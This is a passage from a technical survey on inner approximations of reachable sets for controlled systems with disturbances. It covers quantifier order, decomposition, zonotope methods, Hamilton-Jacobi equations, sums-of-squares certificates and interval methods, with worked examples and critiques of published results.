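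This repair also changes the quantifier order. A control value fixed in advance cannot depend on the disturbance, so the method in effect puts every ∃ variable first. The result is still an inner approximation, but for a ∀d∃u problem with a narrow target it can be empty no matter how small the pieces are, as in the sentence with x + y = 0.

When the problem has only ∀ variables, nothing is lost in this way, and the gain can be large. One benchmark is to find the points in a square that the hand of a moving robot arm never comes too close to. Without splitting the time domain, the program leaves 93 per cent of the square undecided. Splitting it only where the method for a single quantifier allows reduces this to 52 per cent, and the midpoint method reduces it to 9.2 per cent.

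### Controls chosen separately

"There is a u that does both A and B" is stronger than "there is a u that does A, and there is a u that does B". The earlier drone satisfies only the second statement, because it could either reach the goal or avoid the unsafe stretch, but not both. When a program treats the coordinates of a system one at a time, it mistakenly replaces the first statement with the second.

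Goubault and Putot used a general-purpose algebra program that timed out on the full vehicle problem but solved it for each coordinate separately. It found positions from −0.1 to 0.595 along the initial heading, and headings from −0.015 to 0.015. Together, these intervals do not give an inner approximation of the joint set, because the two queries use different arrival times. The vehicle can be at −0.1 only at time 0, and it can have a heading of 0.015 only after half a second.

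Their repair assigns each ∃ variable to one coordinate and puts ∀ in front of it in the problems for all the others. For example, let

z₁ = 2 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄,

z₂ = −1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 5x₄,

with every x in [−1, 1] and the order ∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃∃x₄. Separate calculations give [−3, 7] for z₁ and [−7, 5] for z₂. But the point (7, 5) is not reachable for every x₂. To get z₁ = 7 when x₂ = −1, x₁ must be 1, and to get z₂ = 5 when x₂ = 1, x₁ must be −1. If x₁ and x₃ serve z₁ and x₄ serves z₂, the separate problems give [−1, 5] and [−3, 1], and the rectangle formed by these intervals is a valid inner approximation. The choices of x₃ and x₄ still depend on each other, and the proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that compatible choices exist.

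Hamilton-Jacobi computations have the same problem at a larger scale. They require so much computation that it helps to split a system into smaller subsystems, solve each one, and combine the results. In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, computing a set for a car with three coordinates takes about 80 minutes directly and about 30 seconds by decomposition. However, the subsystems often share a control, and each calculation selects that control without accounting for the other subsystems.

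Suppose one remote control steers two drones. After a second, their positions are x₀ + a and y₀ + a, with the same a in [−1, 1], and the goal is to have both within 0.2 of zero. From (0.5, −0.5), one drone needs an a between −0.7 and −0.3, and the other needs one between 0.3 and 0.7. Each drone can reach its goal alone, so the intersection of the two subsystem sets contains this state, but no signal brings both drones to their goals. Now suppose the situation is unsafe if either drone ends more than 0.2 from zero. Each drone can avoid this alone, so neither subsystem's minimal set contains (0.5, −0.5), even though every signal leaves at least one drone more than 0.2 from zero.

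For systems with a shared control and no disturbance, the results for time-point sets are:

| Set | Target | Combined subsystem sets |
|---|---|---|
| maximal, ∃u | both subsystems in their targets | intersection, may be too large |
| maximal, ∃u | at least one in its target | union, exact |
| minimal, ∀u | both subsystems in their targets | intersection, exact |
| minimal, ∀u | at least one in its target | union, may be too small |

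The quantifier distributes exactly over the connective for ∃ over "or" and ∀ over "and". The other two cases are inexact, and both errors are unsafe. The maximal set includes states from which the control cannot reach the goal, and the minimal set omits states from which the control cannot avoid danger.

If each subsystem has its own control, the controls cannot conflict. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) reconstructs the full set exactly for decoupled subsystems, even with a worst-case disturbance. A shared disturbance makes the two exact rows of the table inexact, but in the harmless direction. The separate calculations let the disturbance act differently against each subsystem, which it cannot do in reality, so the maximal set comes out too small and the minimal set too large.

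*Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) calls the conflict between controls the "leaking corner problem". For tasks with several goals and constraints, which require many intersections, the paper first checks whether a control policy for the whole task still exists. It then computes the least restrictive set of control values that lets the system follow such a policy. In the drone example, the sets of suitable controls, [−0.7, −0.3] and [0.3, 0.7], do not overlap, so the state (0.5, −0.5) must be removed. When a task runs over many steps, removing one state can leave another without a suitable control, so the check must be repeated until it removes no more states. *Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition* (2024) also combines decomposition with sets of admissible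 controls.

Tubes add another conflict because ∃t does not distribute over "and" either. Two drones with separate controls may pass through their goals at different times. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* therefore combines the subsystem sets at each time and then takes the union over all times. For maximal tubes without a disturbance, the union is exact. For minimal tubes, the paper claims that the union is exact if none of the time-point sets is empty, but this condition is not sufficient. A counterexample adds to the earlier system, with speed u in [1, 2], a coordinate y between 0 and 1 that never changes and slows the motion to x′ = (1 − y)u. The unsafe points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A system that starts at (0, 1) stays there, so no time-point set is empty. But the union omits (0.5, 0), from which the system always passes through (1, 0) within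 half a second.

### Reading a pair of bounds

If an inner and an outer approximation of the same set are close together, both are close to the exact set, and the gap between them measures only numerical error. The program of Goubault and colleagues approximates one quantified set from both sides by sorting boxes of states into those inside the set, those outside it and those still undecided. For one version of the vehicle problem, it proves that the set of reachable positions along the initial heading contains [−0.96, 2.96] and lies within [−1.01, 3.01].

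The comparison is invalid when the two bounds approximate different sets. In the product example, [4, 12] is an outer approximation of the values reachable for every x. The same method gives an inner approximation of all products that can occur, where x is also quantified by ∃. Both variables then add their least influence, which gives 8 ± (1 + 3), or [4, 12] again. A reader who treats these as bounds on one set will wrongly conclude that it is exactly [4, 12], when the exact sets are [5, 9] and [3, 15], respectively.

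A mismatch is less dangerous when the inner approximation is of the smaller set and the outer approximation is of the larger. With r = 0.4 in the line example, an inner approximation of ∃u∀d and an outer approximation of ∀d∃u bracket both sets, but the gap never closes, because one set is empty and the other has half-width 1.4. However, a gap that remains as the computation gets finer does not prove a mismatch. Wetzlinger and Althoff's two approximations of the minimal set also keep a gap.

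Two methods can also compute different sets from the same definition. Hamilton-Jacobi methods solve an equation for a value function and collect the states where the value is at most zero. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) shows that this can fail when the set of allowed inputs is not convex. In its example, a point moves by x₁′ = a + b and x₂′ = 1. The control a lies in [−1, 1], the disturbance b can only be −1 or 1, and the obstacle is the single point (0, 0). The value is zero at every state (0, −s) for s up to the horizon, so the method treats a collision from these states as unavoidable. The disturbance can bring the point arbitrarily close to the obstacle by switching quickly, but it cannot force an exact hit because it cannot cancel a control of 0.

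For an obstacle, this error only makes the method too cautious. If the controller could use only the values −1 and 1 and the point were its goal, the same error would add states from which the controller cannot guarantee reaching the goal.

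## Inner approximations for linear systems

In a linear system, control and disturbance each shift the state by an amount that does not depend on the state or the other input. The quantifiers therefore become sums and differences of sets, as they did for the drone on the line. The remaining difficulty is computing them in many dimensions without enlarging the result.

### The set for one arrival time

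Let x′ = Ax + Bu + Ed, where A, B and E are constant matrices. Without inputs, the state at time t is e^{At}x₀, where e^{At} is the matrix exponential, the counterpart for matrices of the ordinary exponential function. Each input adds a shift:

ξ(t) = e^{At}x₀ + z_u + z_d, with z_u = ∫₀ᵗ e^{A(t−s)}Bu(s) ds

and the same expression with E and d for z_d. Let Z_u and Z_d be the sets of all shifts that the allowed signals can produce by time t.

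An initial state x₀ belongs to the ∃u∀d set of a target T if some z_u puts e^{At}x₀ + z_u + z_d in T for every z_d in Z_d. By the definition of the Minkowski difference, this means that e^{At}x₀ + z_u lies in T ⊖ Z_d. Such a z_u exists exactly when e^{At}x₀ lies in (T ⊖ Z_d) ⊕ −Z_u, where −Z_u contains the negatives of the shifts in Z_u. Undoing the matrix exponential gives

∃u∀d: e^{−At}((T ⊖ Z_d) ⊕ −Z_u).

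For ∀u∃d, every z_u must leave e^{At}x₀ + z_u at a point from which some z_d leads into T. These points form the set T ⊕ −Z_d, so

∀u∃d: e^{−At}((T ⊕ −Z_d) ⊖ Z_u).

The argument works for sets of any shape, but Z_u and Z_d can be awkward to work with. For the earlier car under a one-second push between −1 and 1, constant pushes produce only a line segment of position and velocity shifts. Pushes that vary over time fill a lens of area 2/3 around that segment. An inner approximation of the ∃u∀d set needs an outer approximation of Z_d, so the segment can't be used in place of Z_d when the push is a disturbance.

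### Subtracting before adding

The formula for the ∀d∃u set is e^{−At}((T ⊕ −Z_u) ⊖ Z_d), which differs from the one for ∃u∀d only in the order of the two operations. For any sets S, U and D,

(S ⊖ D) ⊕ U ⊆ (S ⊕ U) ⊖ D.

To prove this, take x in the left side and write x = p + u, where u is in U and p + d is in S for every d in D. Then x + d = (p + d) + u lies in S ⊕ U for every d, so x is in the right side. The converse fails in general because, for x in the right side, each d has some u in U with x + d − u in S, but this u may change with d.

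Let S be the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1, which has area 2, and let U and D both be the segment from −0.5 to 0.5 along the x-axis. Subtracting D first leaves the smaller diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 0.5, and adding U stretches it into a hexagon of area 1.5. Adding U first and then subtracting D gives back S.

The hexagon is the original diamond without its top and bottom tips, where |y| > 0.5. At those heights the diamond is less than 1 wide, but the disturbance can spread the state over a width of 1. A control can cancel the disturbance there only if it is chosen after the disturbance is known.

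In *Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list two further inclusions that matter in programs. If a program cuts the target into pieces, subtracts the disturbance from each piece and joins the results, it gets an inner approximation of what subtracting from the whole target would give. For the pieces [0, 1] and [1, 2] and a disturbance of up to 0.5 in either direction, it finds only the points 0.5 and 1.5, while the whole target gives [0.5, 1.5].

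The other inclusion concerns linear maps, such as dropping a coordinate. Applying the map before subtracting the disturbance can give an unsafe result. Suppose the disturbance shifts the state by up to 0.5 along the y-axis and the target is again the diamond. Subtracting first and then dropping y gives [−0.5, 0.5]. Dropping y first removes the disturbance and gives [−1, 1]. This interval includes x = 0.8, where the diamond is only 0.4 high, so the disturbance can push the state out of the target from any position there.

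### One step at a time

In discrete time, the system is xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + Edₖ, and the same reasoning applies to a single step. Write BU and ED for the sets of shifts that the two inputs can cause in one step, and start from X₀ = T. Then

Xₖ₊₁ = A⁻¹((Xₖ ⊖ ED) ⊕ −BU).

*Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) uses this recursion. The recursion requires A to be invertible, which is always true if the model comes from sampling a continuous linear system. The set Xₖ contains the states from which the control can reach the target in exactly k steps. Also allowing fewer steps would require a union at each stage, which may not be convex.

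This is the backward procedure of Bertsekas and Rhodes for a linear system. Iterating it produces a feedback set, because the controller picks each input after measuring where in the previous target the state landed. The time-point formula, applied to all steps at once, subtracts every disturbance before adding any control, so it gives the open-loop set. By the inclusion proved above, this set is contained in the feedback set.

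The loss grows with the number of steps. Let xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + dₖ with |uₖ| ≤ 1 and |dₖ| ≤ 0.5, and let the target be |x| ≤ 0.6. The recursion adds 0.5 to the half-width at each step, so the half-width is 5.6 after ten steps. The open-loop set is empty from the second step on, because two disturbances can spread the state over a width of 2 and the target is only 1.2 wide.

For the unstable system xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ + dₖ with the same bounds, the recursion gives half-widths of 0.55, 0.525 and so on, approaching 0.5. From x = 0.5, full control brings the doubled state back to zero, and the disturbance then moves it by at most 0.5. The interval [−0.5, 0.5] is therefore robustly invariant, meaning the controller can keep the state there for any number of steps. The open-loop set is again empty from the second step on.

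In continuous time, repeating the ∃u∀d formula over short intervals gives the minmax construction with corrections.

Feedback makes the computation harder, because the two operations suit different descriptions of a set. If inequalities describe a polytope, subtracting is easy: each face moves inwards by the furthest the disturbance can push in that direction. Adding is hard, since the sum can have many more faces than either set. A zonotope makes the opposite trade. It is a set of the form

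c + θ₁g₁ + … + θ_N g_N, with every θᵢ in [−1, 1],

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are the generators. To add two zonotopes, one adds their centres and joins their lists of generators, but subtraction is difficult. The open-loop formula requires one subtraction followed by one addition, so a single change of description is enough. The recursion has to subtract from a sum at every step after the first.

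### Open-loop sets for large continuous systems

The algorithms of Wetzlinger and Althoff use the open-loop formulas. The target is a polytope given by inequalities, and U and D are zonotopes. For ∃u∀d, the algorithms subtract the disturbance's shifts from the polytope, convert the result into a constrained zonotope (a zonotope whose factors θᵢ must also satisfy linear equations) and add the control's shifts.

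They divide time into steps to compute an inner and an outer approximation of the shifts. The inner approximation allows only inputs that are constant during each step. The outer one expands the matrix exponential into a power series and lets each term use its own input value, which includes combinations no signal can produce. For the car with the one-second push, the inner approximation with one step is a line segment of area 0, and the outer one is a rectangle of area 2. With a hundred steps, the areas are about 0.667 and 0.687, and the exact area is 2/3.

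The table shows how the rule from the previous section is applied in each of the six bounds. The computational complexity is for a state with n coordinates and a fixed number of time steps, when the number of inequalities and generators grows in proportion to n.

| Set | Bound | Disturbance's effect | Control's effect | Cost grows as | Error for ever smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃u∀d, one time | inner | overestimated | underestimated | n^4.5 | vanishes |
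| ∃u∀d, one time | outer | underestimated | overestimated | n^4.5 | vanishes |
| ∀u∃d, one time | inner | underestimated | overestimated | n^4.5 | remains |
| ∀u∃d, one time | outer | overestimated | underestimated | n³ | remains |
| ∃u∀d, tube | inner | overestimated | underestimated | n^4.5 | remains |
| ∀u∃d, tube | outer | overestimated | a few signals only | n^4.5 | remains |

The inner and outer bounds on the ∀u∃d set at a single time retain an error because the formula adds the disturbance set to the polytope before subtracting the control set. For the inner bound, Wetzlinger and Althoff subtract first, which causes the loss described earlier. For the outer bound, they move each face of the polytope outwards and add no new faces. If the polytope is the diamond and the disturbance is the segment along the x-axis, the exact sum is a hexagon of area 4, but moving the four faces gives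 a diamond of area 4.5. Also measuring the sum in the vertical direction cuts off the extra tips at the top and bottom and makes the result exact. In higher dimensions, using more directions also reduces the error but takes more computation.

For the ∀u∃d tube, the method computes the tube for the control signal that stays at the centre of U. It then intersects this tube with bounds from 2n other signals, chosen to make the tube as small as possible along each coordinate axis.

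The first experiment is a pursuit game with four coordinates, the relative positions and velocities of two players in the plane. The collision set is a cube of side 1, and the horizon is one second. With a hundred time steps, the outer approximation of the ∀u∃d tube took 0.11 seconds and the inner approximation of the ∃u∀d tube took 0.12. A Hamilton-Jacobi program took about 2.4 seconds for each tube with 15 grid points per coordinate, and 194 to 197 seconds with 35 (1.5 million points in total).

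Wetzlinger and Althoff describe the results as similar and show this with plots, but they do not measure the gap. They attribute some of the deviation to the definitions, since Hamilton-Jacobi methods let the players react. In this game the two players have identical sets of shifts, so the effect of the order is easy to compute for a single arrival time. After one second, the exact ∃u∀d set has about 77 per cent of the volume of the ∀d∃u set. The feedback set lies between them, so even an exact open-loop result may be visibly smaller than the grid result.

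A linearised quadrotor with 12 coordinates, far too many for such grids, serves as a test of the ∃u∀d tube. The target is a set in which a known controller can keep the vehicle forever, and the tube contains states from which the control can bring the vehicle into that set within a second. Computing three versions of the tube, with different bounds on control and disturbance, took 6.3 seconds in total, with a thousand time steps each.

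The largest tests use a line of trucks, with three coordinates per truck and the leading vehicle's acceleration as the disturbance. Wetzlinger and Althoff stopped every run after 100 seconds. These are the largest systems that each algorithm finished:

| Computation | Coordinates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ∀u∃d at one time, outer | 2001 | 84 s |
| ∃u∀d at one time, inner | 999 | 45 s |
| ∃u∀d tube, inner | 300 | 22 s |
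| ∀u∃d tube, outer | 99 | 70 s |

These runs measure only speed, not how much of the exact sets the inner approximations fill, because no other method provided a reference at this size.

The inner approximation of the ∃u∀d tube is also flawed, because for each time step the algorithm computes the control's shifts for an arrival at the beginning of the step but scales them as if the arrival came at the end. An example is x′ = −x + u with |u| ≤ 1, no disturbance, the target [5, 5.1], and an arrival time between one and two seconds. From x₀ = 11.86, full control brings the state to about 4.995 after one second, and the state keeps falling, so it misses the target. But with steps of 0.01 seconds, the algorithm's set for the first step begins at about 11.857 and includes x₀.

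The error shrinks as the step gets smaller. If U contains zero, scaling the shifts to the beginning of the step removes the error. All the paper's experiments use intervals that begin at time zero. In the example, such an interval would hide the error, because the system can reach the target from 11.86 slightly before one second.

The published proof has a second weak point. One step subtracts the disturbance from the union of the targets at different times and treats the result as a subset of the union of the separate differences. In general, only the reverse inclusion holds. The final formula subtracts the disturbance from two sets separately and takes the convex hull of the results, so it may still be right in this respect, but the proof does not establish it.

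Wetzlinger and Althoff note that their sets are limited to feed-forward controllers, which follow a plan fixed in advance.

### Keeping the state in a region

Kaynama and colleagues start from feedback control and nonanticipative disturbance strategies. They approximate their discriminating kernel for a region K and a time τ with a chain of maximal reachable sets over short time intervals.

The method first removes from K a margin equal to the system's greatest speed times the longest interval, leaving K↓. It then works backwards from the final time. Each new set consists of the states in K↓ from which the control can reach the set computed before it in one interval. The control can therefore bring the state into K↓ at every division point, and the state cannot cross the margin between two such points. The result is an inner approximation for any number of intervals, unlike the discrete kernels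 of Cardaliaguet and colleagues.

In the drone example with |u| ≤ 0.5, |d| ≤ 1 and K = [−2, 2], the wind is stronger than the motors and can push the drone outwards at a net speed of 0.5. The exact kernel over one second is therefore [−1.5, 1.5]. With intervals of 0.1 seconds, the margin is 0.15 and the method gives [−1.35, 1.35]. With intervals of 0.01 seconds, it gives [−1.485, 1.485]. Kaynama and colleagues prove that, as the intervals are refined, the method recovers every state from which the control can keep the system in the interior of K.

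For linear systems, they compute the sets with ellipsoids. Each reachable set contains a family of ellipsoids that touch its boundary in chosen directions, and the algorithm follows one ellipsoid per direction. The intersection of an ellipsoid with K↓ is generally not an ellipsoid, so the algorithm replaces it with the largest ellipsoid inside it. The union of the final ellipsoids is the inner approximation. The amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of coordinates, and in proportion to the number of directions and intervals. Shorter intervals require more replacements but gave more accurate results in their experiments, probably because the margin is smaller and the sets change little from one interval to the next.

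Their main example is again a linearised quadrotor with 12 coordinates, which must stay within limits on position, speed and angles for two seconds. With 15 random directions and 200 intervals, the computation took 35 minutes on a 2.8 GHz computer. From one starting state, a standard controller left the safe region after 1.8 seconds because its motors reached their limits. A second controller, which overrode the first at the edge of the precomputed sets, kept the vehicle inside the region. It moved on to the next set only when necessary, so it kept the vehicle safe for 4.43 seconds using sets computed for two seconds.

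The simulation used random wind, so it did not test the worst case, where the guarantee depends on the proof. The proof covers the linear model, which describes the vehicle near hovering, but the constraints allow roll and pitch of up to 90 degrees. The disturbance bound includes the wind but not the linear model's error at such angles.

The same method can sometimes prove safety without a time limit. If every state in one of the computed ellipsoids can return to that ellipsoid after one interval, the control can repeat this for ever. The states the system passes through during the interval form a robustly invariant set. In an example with two coordinates, the condition held after 94 of 100 intervals. Kaynama and colleagues then needed only the sets from that interval, and the controller kept the state in the region until they ended the simulation at 25 seconds.

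### Zonotopes in discrete time

For discrete-time systems with polytopic sets, one can compute the recursion exactly by combining state and control into one vector and then projecting out the control. Yang and Ozay put the practical limit of this approach at about four state coordinates. They instead use zonotopes, for which adding the control's shifts is trivial, and approximate the subtraction.

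Their method encloses the disturbance set in a zonotope whose generators are shortened copies of the current set's generators. If the current set has generators gᵢ and the enclosure has generators αᵢgᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and 1, their Minkowski difference has generators (1 − αᵢ)gᵢ. A linear program finds small values of αᵢ. Because the enclosure contains the disturbance set, this difference is an inner approximation of the exact difference between the current set and the disturbance set.

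The earlier diamond is a zonotope with the generators (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Enclosing the segment from −0.5 to 0.5 along the x-axis takes half of each generator, which leaves (0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.25). These generate the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 0.5, which is the exact difference. Adding the control's segment appends the generator (0.5, 0) and gives the hexagon of area 1.5.

With more than two coordinates, the difference of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope, so the computed set is usually smaller than the exact one. To measure the loss, Yang and Ozay run the recursion again with a zonotope inside the disturbance set, which gives an outer approximation of the same ∃u∀d set. The linear program has a condition for every corner of the disturbance set, and if this set is a box, the number of corners doubles with each added coordinate.

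Every step adds the control's generators to the list, so the sets grow more complicated. The usual remedies, developed for forward reachability, enlarge the zonotope. Yang and Ozay instead replace two generators with their sum or their difference. The new zonotope lies inside the old one because the two factors θ must now be equal or opposite. The choice of pair matters, since merging the two generators of the diamond would reduce it to a line segment. Yang and Ozay prefer short or nearly parallel generators.

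Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, and the intersection of two zonotopes may not be a zonotope, which is a problem when the state must also stay inside a safe region at every step. Constrained zonotopes remove both limits, because they can represent any bounded polytope and their intersections are again constrained zonotopes. Subtraction becomes hard, however. Yang and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute a polynomial-size description of the exact difference unless P = NP, which would mean that many problems believed to be intractable have fast solutions.

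The proof uses the fact that a zonotope Z lies inside a constrained zonotope C exactly when the zero vector belongs to C ⊖ Z. Given a compact description of C ⊖ Z, a linear program could check this quickly. But deciding whether Z lies inside C is known to be hard, so no fast algorithm can find such a description unless P = NP.

They therefore compute an inner approximation of the difference, a constrained zonotope whose generators are again shortened copies of the original ones. Optimising the lengths directly gives a problem with products of unknowns. They instead enclose the disturbance first and then subtract, as in the earlier method, which requires only a linear program of polynomial size. The result depends on how the set is described as well as on its shape, and every constrained zonotope has some description, possibly with many redundant generators, for which the method is exact.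 In their experiments, the sets were larger than those from plain zonotopes, especially when the state was constrained, and the method scaled better than a Hamilton-Jacobi program.

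## Inner approximations for nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, the effect of an input depends on the state and on the other input, so there are no fixed sets of shifts to add and subtract. Hamilton-Jacobi methods assign each state a number whose sign shows whether the control can succeed from there. They account for feedback, but the computation they need grows very quickly with the number of coordinates, and a computed solution needs a separate proof before anyone can rely on it. Interval methods follow a whole family of trajectories at once and bound how strongly each input can change the outcome. They often produce proven results within seconds, but the proof may be for a quantifier order that no real controller satisfies.

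### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Let l be a function of the state that is at most zero on the target T and positive elsewhere. For the goal [−0.4, 0.4], one such function is l(x) = |x| − 0.4. Suppose the system is in state x at time t, and the disturbance can respond to the control. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest value of l that the control can guarantee to reach between t and the horizon H. The maximal tube is the sublevel set of states with V(x, 0) ≤ 0.

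The value function solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

∂V/∂t + min{0, min_u max_d ∇V·f(x, u, d)} = 0, with V(x, H) = l(x),

where ∇V is the vector of partial derivatives of V with respect to the state coordinates. A program starts from l at time H and works backwards. The inner expression min_u max_d ∇V·f, called the Hamiltonian, is the lowest rate of change of V that the control can enforce against the worst disturbance. The outer minimum with 0 keeps V from rising when more time is available, so a state that can reach the goal in one second still counts when the horizon is two. Without this minimum, the equation is the one from Chen's slides, which gives a time-point set.

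The order of min and max in the Hamiltonian encodes the order of the quantifiers. For an unsafe region the Hamiltonian becomes max_u min_d, and the sublevel set is the minimal tube. If a program evaluates max_d min_u for a goal, it computes the set for a controller that sees the current disturbance. The two orders give the same result under Isaacs' condition. The condition fails in the earlier example x′ = (u − d)² with the requirement x(1) ≤ 0.5, where the time-point equation gives V(x, 0) = x + 0.5 with min_u max_d and x − 0.5 with max_d min_u. This difference in order accounts for the whole gap between the two sets found there.

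For the drone x′ = u + d with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5, the Hamiltonian for a goal is −0.5·|∂V/∂x|. With τ = H − t for the remaining time, the solution is

V = max(|x| − 0.5τ, 0) − 0.4.

At τ = 2, V is at most zero for |x| ≤ 1.4, which is the tube found earlier. If [−0.4, 0.4] is unsafe instead, the Hamiltonian is +0.5·|∂V/∂x|, its minimum with 0 is 0, and V stays equal to l. The minimal tube is then [−0.4, 0.4] itself, because the control is stronger than the wind.

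Few systems have a simple closed-form solution, so programs usually compute V on a grid. Storing V at a single time in double precision takes eight terabytes on the earlier six-coordinate grid of a trillion points. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 64 and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation becomes 128 times as large.

### From a computed solution to a proof

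A grid solution has errors of either sign. Suppose the drone has two seconds to reach one of two goals, x ≤ −1.05 or x ≥ 1.05. Against the worst wind it can cover a distance of 1, so V(x, 0) = 0.05 − |x| near the middle, and a drone that starts within 0.05 of zero will fail. If the grid has points at −0.1 and 0.1 and none between them, V is −0.05 at both. Interpolation then gives −0.05 at x = 0 too, so the program wrongly accepts that start. The artificial smoothing that many numerical schemes add for stability also lowers V at ridges like this one.

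If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, then in one dimension it can exceed the interpolated value by at most Lh/2, where h is the grid spacing. In the example this bound is 0.1, and accepting only states with an interpolated value of −0.1 or less excludes the falsely accepted ones. But this margin covers only the error from interpolating between grid points. The computed values at the grid points also have errors, and bounding those requires an analysis of the numerical scheme.

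Neural networks avoid the grid. Training adjusts a network until it nearly satisfies the equation at randomly sampled states and times. However, small errors at the samples do not make the sublevel set an inner approximation. Take the same drone and l(x) = |x| + 0.1, which is positive everywhere, so that no state belongs to the goal at all. The function

W = |x| + 0.1 − 0.5τ

has the right final values and satisfies the equation exactly at every state except x = 0. Yet with two seconds left, W is at most zero for |x| ≤ 0.9, which would mean that the drone can reach an empty goal from all of these states. The true value function is max(|x| − 0.5τ, 0) + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. Random samples will practically never fall on x = 0. A smooth network that resembles W has large errors only in a small region around zero, and the samples can miss that region.

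A proof needs an inequality that holds everywhere, and the function does not have to solve the equation. Let W be a smooth function and k(x, t) a continuous feedback law with values in U, and suppose that for all x, t and d

W(x, H) ≥ l(x) and ∂W/∂t + ∇W·f(x, k(x, t), d) ≤ 0.

Under this law, W cannot increase along any trajectory, whatever the disturbance does. A system that starts with W ≤ 0 therefore ends with W ≤ 0, so l ≤ 0 and the state is in the goal. The states with W(x, 0) ≤ 0 form an inner approximation of the set of states from which feedback reaches the goal. The false solution fails this test because any smooth version of it has zero slope somewhere near x = 0, where the control cannot lower it, while ∂W/∂t is about 0.5.

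Small violations of the second inequality are acceptable if a bound on their size is known everywhere. If the left side is at most ε instead of at most 0, then W + ε(H − t) satisfies the original inequality, and the states with W(x, 0) ≤ −εH form a valid inner approximation. With ε = 0.01 and H = 2 seconds, this excludes the states where W(x, 0) is between −0.02 and 0.

Choosing the law k in advance leaves only ∀ variables, and a program can split their domains without error, as in the earlier midpoint method. Solvers for logical formulas over the real numbers can also do the checking. Goubault and Putot note that one of them, dReal, can confirm a given set up to some resolution but cannot construct it, and is limited to formulas with ∃ before ∀. Even an exact solution of the equation needs care at its zero level, as in the earlier obstacle example with a non-convex set of inputs.

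### Sums of squares

For polynomial systems, a program can search for W and its proof at the same time. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, and finding such a decomposition is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem for which reliable solvers exist. Suppose the drone with |d| ≤ 1/2 uses the law u = −x and has to stay in [−1, 1]. The rate of change of x² is −2(x² − xd), so on the boundary, where x² = 1, it is enough to show that 1 − xd ≥ 0. There we have

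1 − xd = ½(x − d)² + ½(¼ − d²) + ⅜,

and none of the three terms is negative for an allowed d. The interval is therefore robustly invariant. The middle term is how the proof uses the bound on the disturbance: a non-negative multiplier times an expression that is non-negative on D.

The quantifier order depends on which variables the control law may contain. A polynomial u(x) is a controller that acts before it knows d, while u(x, d) is one that knows the current disturbance. Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid W, but any exact decomposition it finds is a proof. Solvers work with rounded numbers, so someone has to check that the decomposition still holds after rounding. When both W and u are unknown, their coefficients multiply each other and the problem is not convex, so programs usually fix one while they improve the other. The problem also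 grows quickly with degree and number of variables. For a polynomial of degree 8 in ten variables, the solver needs a matrix with 1,001 rows.

### How far each input can move the result

Interval methods do not need a function on the whole state space. Goubault and Putot, in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances* (2020), start by bounding the range of f(x) = x² − x on [2, 3]. At the midpoint, f(2.5) = 3.75, and the slope on the interval lies between 3 and 5. Moving half a unit to either side therefore changes f by at least 1.5 and at most 2.5. Because f is continuous, it takes every value in [2.25, 5.25], and none outside [1.25, 6.25]. The exact range is [2, 6]. Both bounds follow from the mean-value theorem, and the inner one needs only an outer bound on the slope. If the possible slopes include 0, the guaranteed change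 is 0 and the inner range shrinks to a point or becomes empty.

With a disturbance, ∃ variables widen the interval and ∀ variables narrow it, as described earlier. For the product z = x·y, with the disturbance x in [3, 5] and the control y in [1, 3], this gave only a single point as the inner approximation, although the exact set is [5, 9]. The 2020 paper gets a larger inner approximation from the same theorem by moving one variable at a time. It first changes x while y stays at its midpoint 2, so each unit of x changes z by 2. It then changes y, and each unit of y changes z by between 3 and 5. The inner approximation becomes 8 ± (3 − 2) = [7, 9], and the outer one becomes 8 ± (5 − 2) = [5, 11].

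Splitting the disturbance's domain is exact here because the ∀ over the disturbance comes first. With pieces of width h, the intersection of the results is [5 + h, 9]. Two pieces are therefore enough to obtain [6, 9], and the result approaches the exact set [5, 9] as h shrinks.

When the final state has several coordinates, each ∃ variable can be used for only one of them, as described earlier, so the inner approximation can be empty. In one example from the 2020 paper, two inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 produce the outputs 2x₁² − x₁x₂ − 1 and x₁² + x₂² − 2. Near the centre, both inputs affect the second output equally strongly, so neither is guaranteed to outweigh the other, and every inner box is empty. Measuring the outputs along tilted axes, chosen so that each input dominates one of them, gives a non-empty parallelogram as the inner approximation.

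### From functions to differential equations

To apply this to x′ = f(x, u, d), we can treat the final state as a function of the initial state and the inputs. This function usually has no formula, but the method requires only an enclosure of one central trajectory and an enclosure of the sensitivities. The sensitivities are the rates at which each coordinate of the final state changes with each initial coordinate and each input. They also satisfy a differential equation, so an ordinary program for outer approximations can compute both enclosures.

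The method thus computes an inner approximation entirely from outer ones. Looser enclosures make the inner approximation smaller, but it is still valid. Goubault and Putot add in their 2019 paper that its own looseness does not build up over time, because the program computes the inner set at each instant from the enclosures and not from the previous inner set, though the enclosures themselves do get looser. The extra computation comes from the sensitivity matrix, which has a column for every uncertain quantity. For a quadrotor model with 14 coordinates over five seconds, computing the outer approximation alone took 6.3 seconds, and computing both took 996 seconds.

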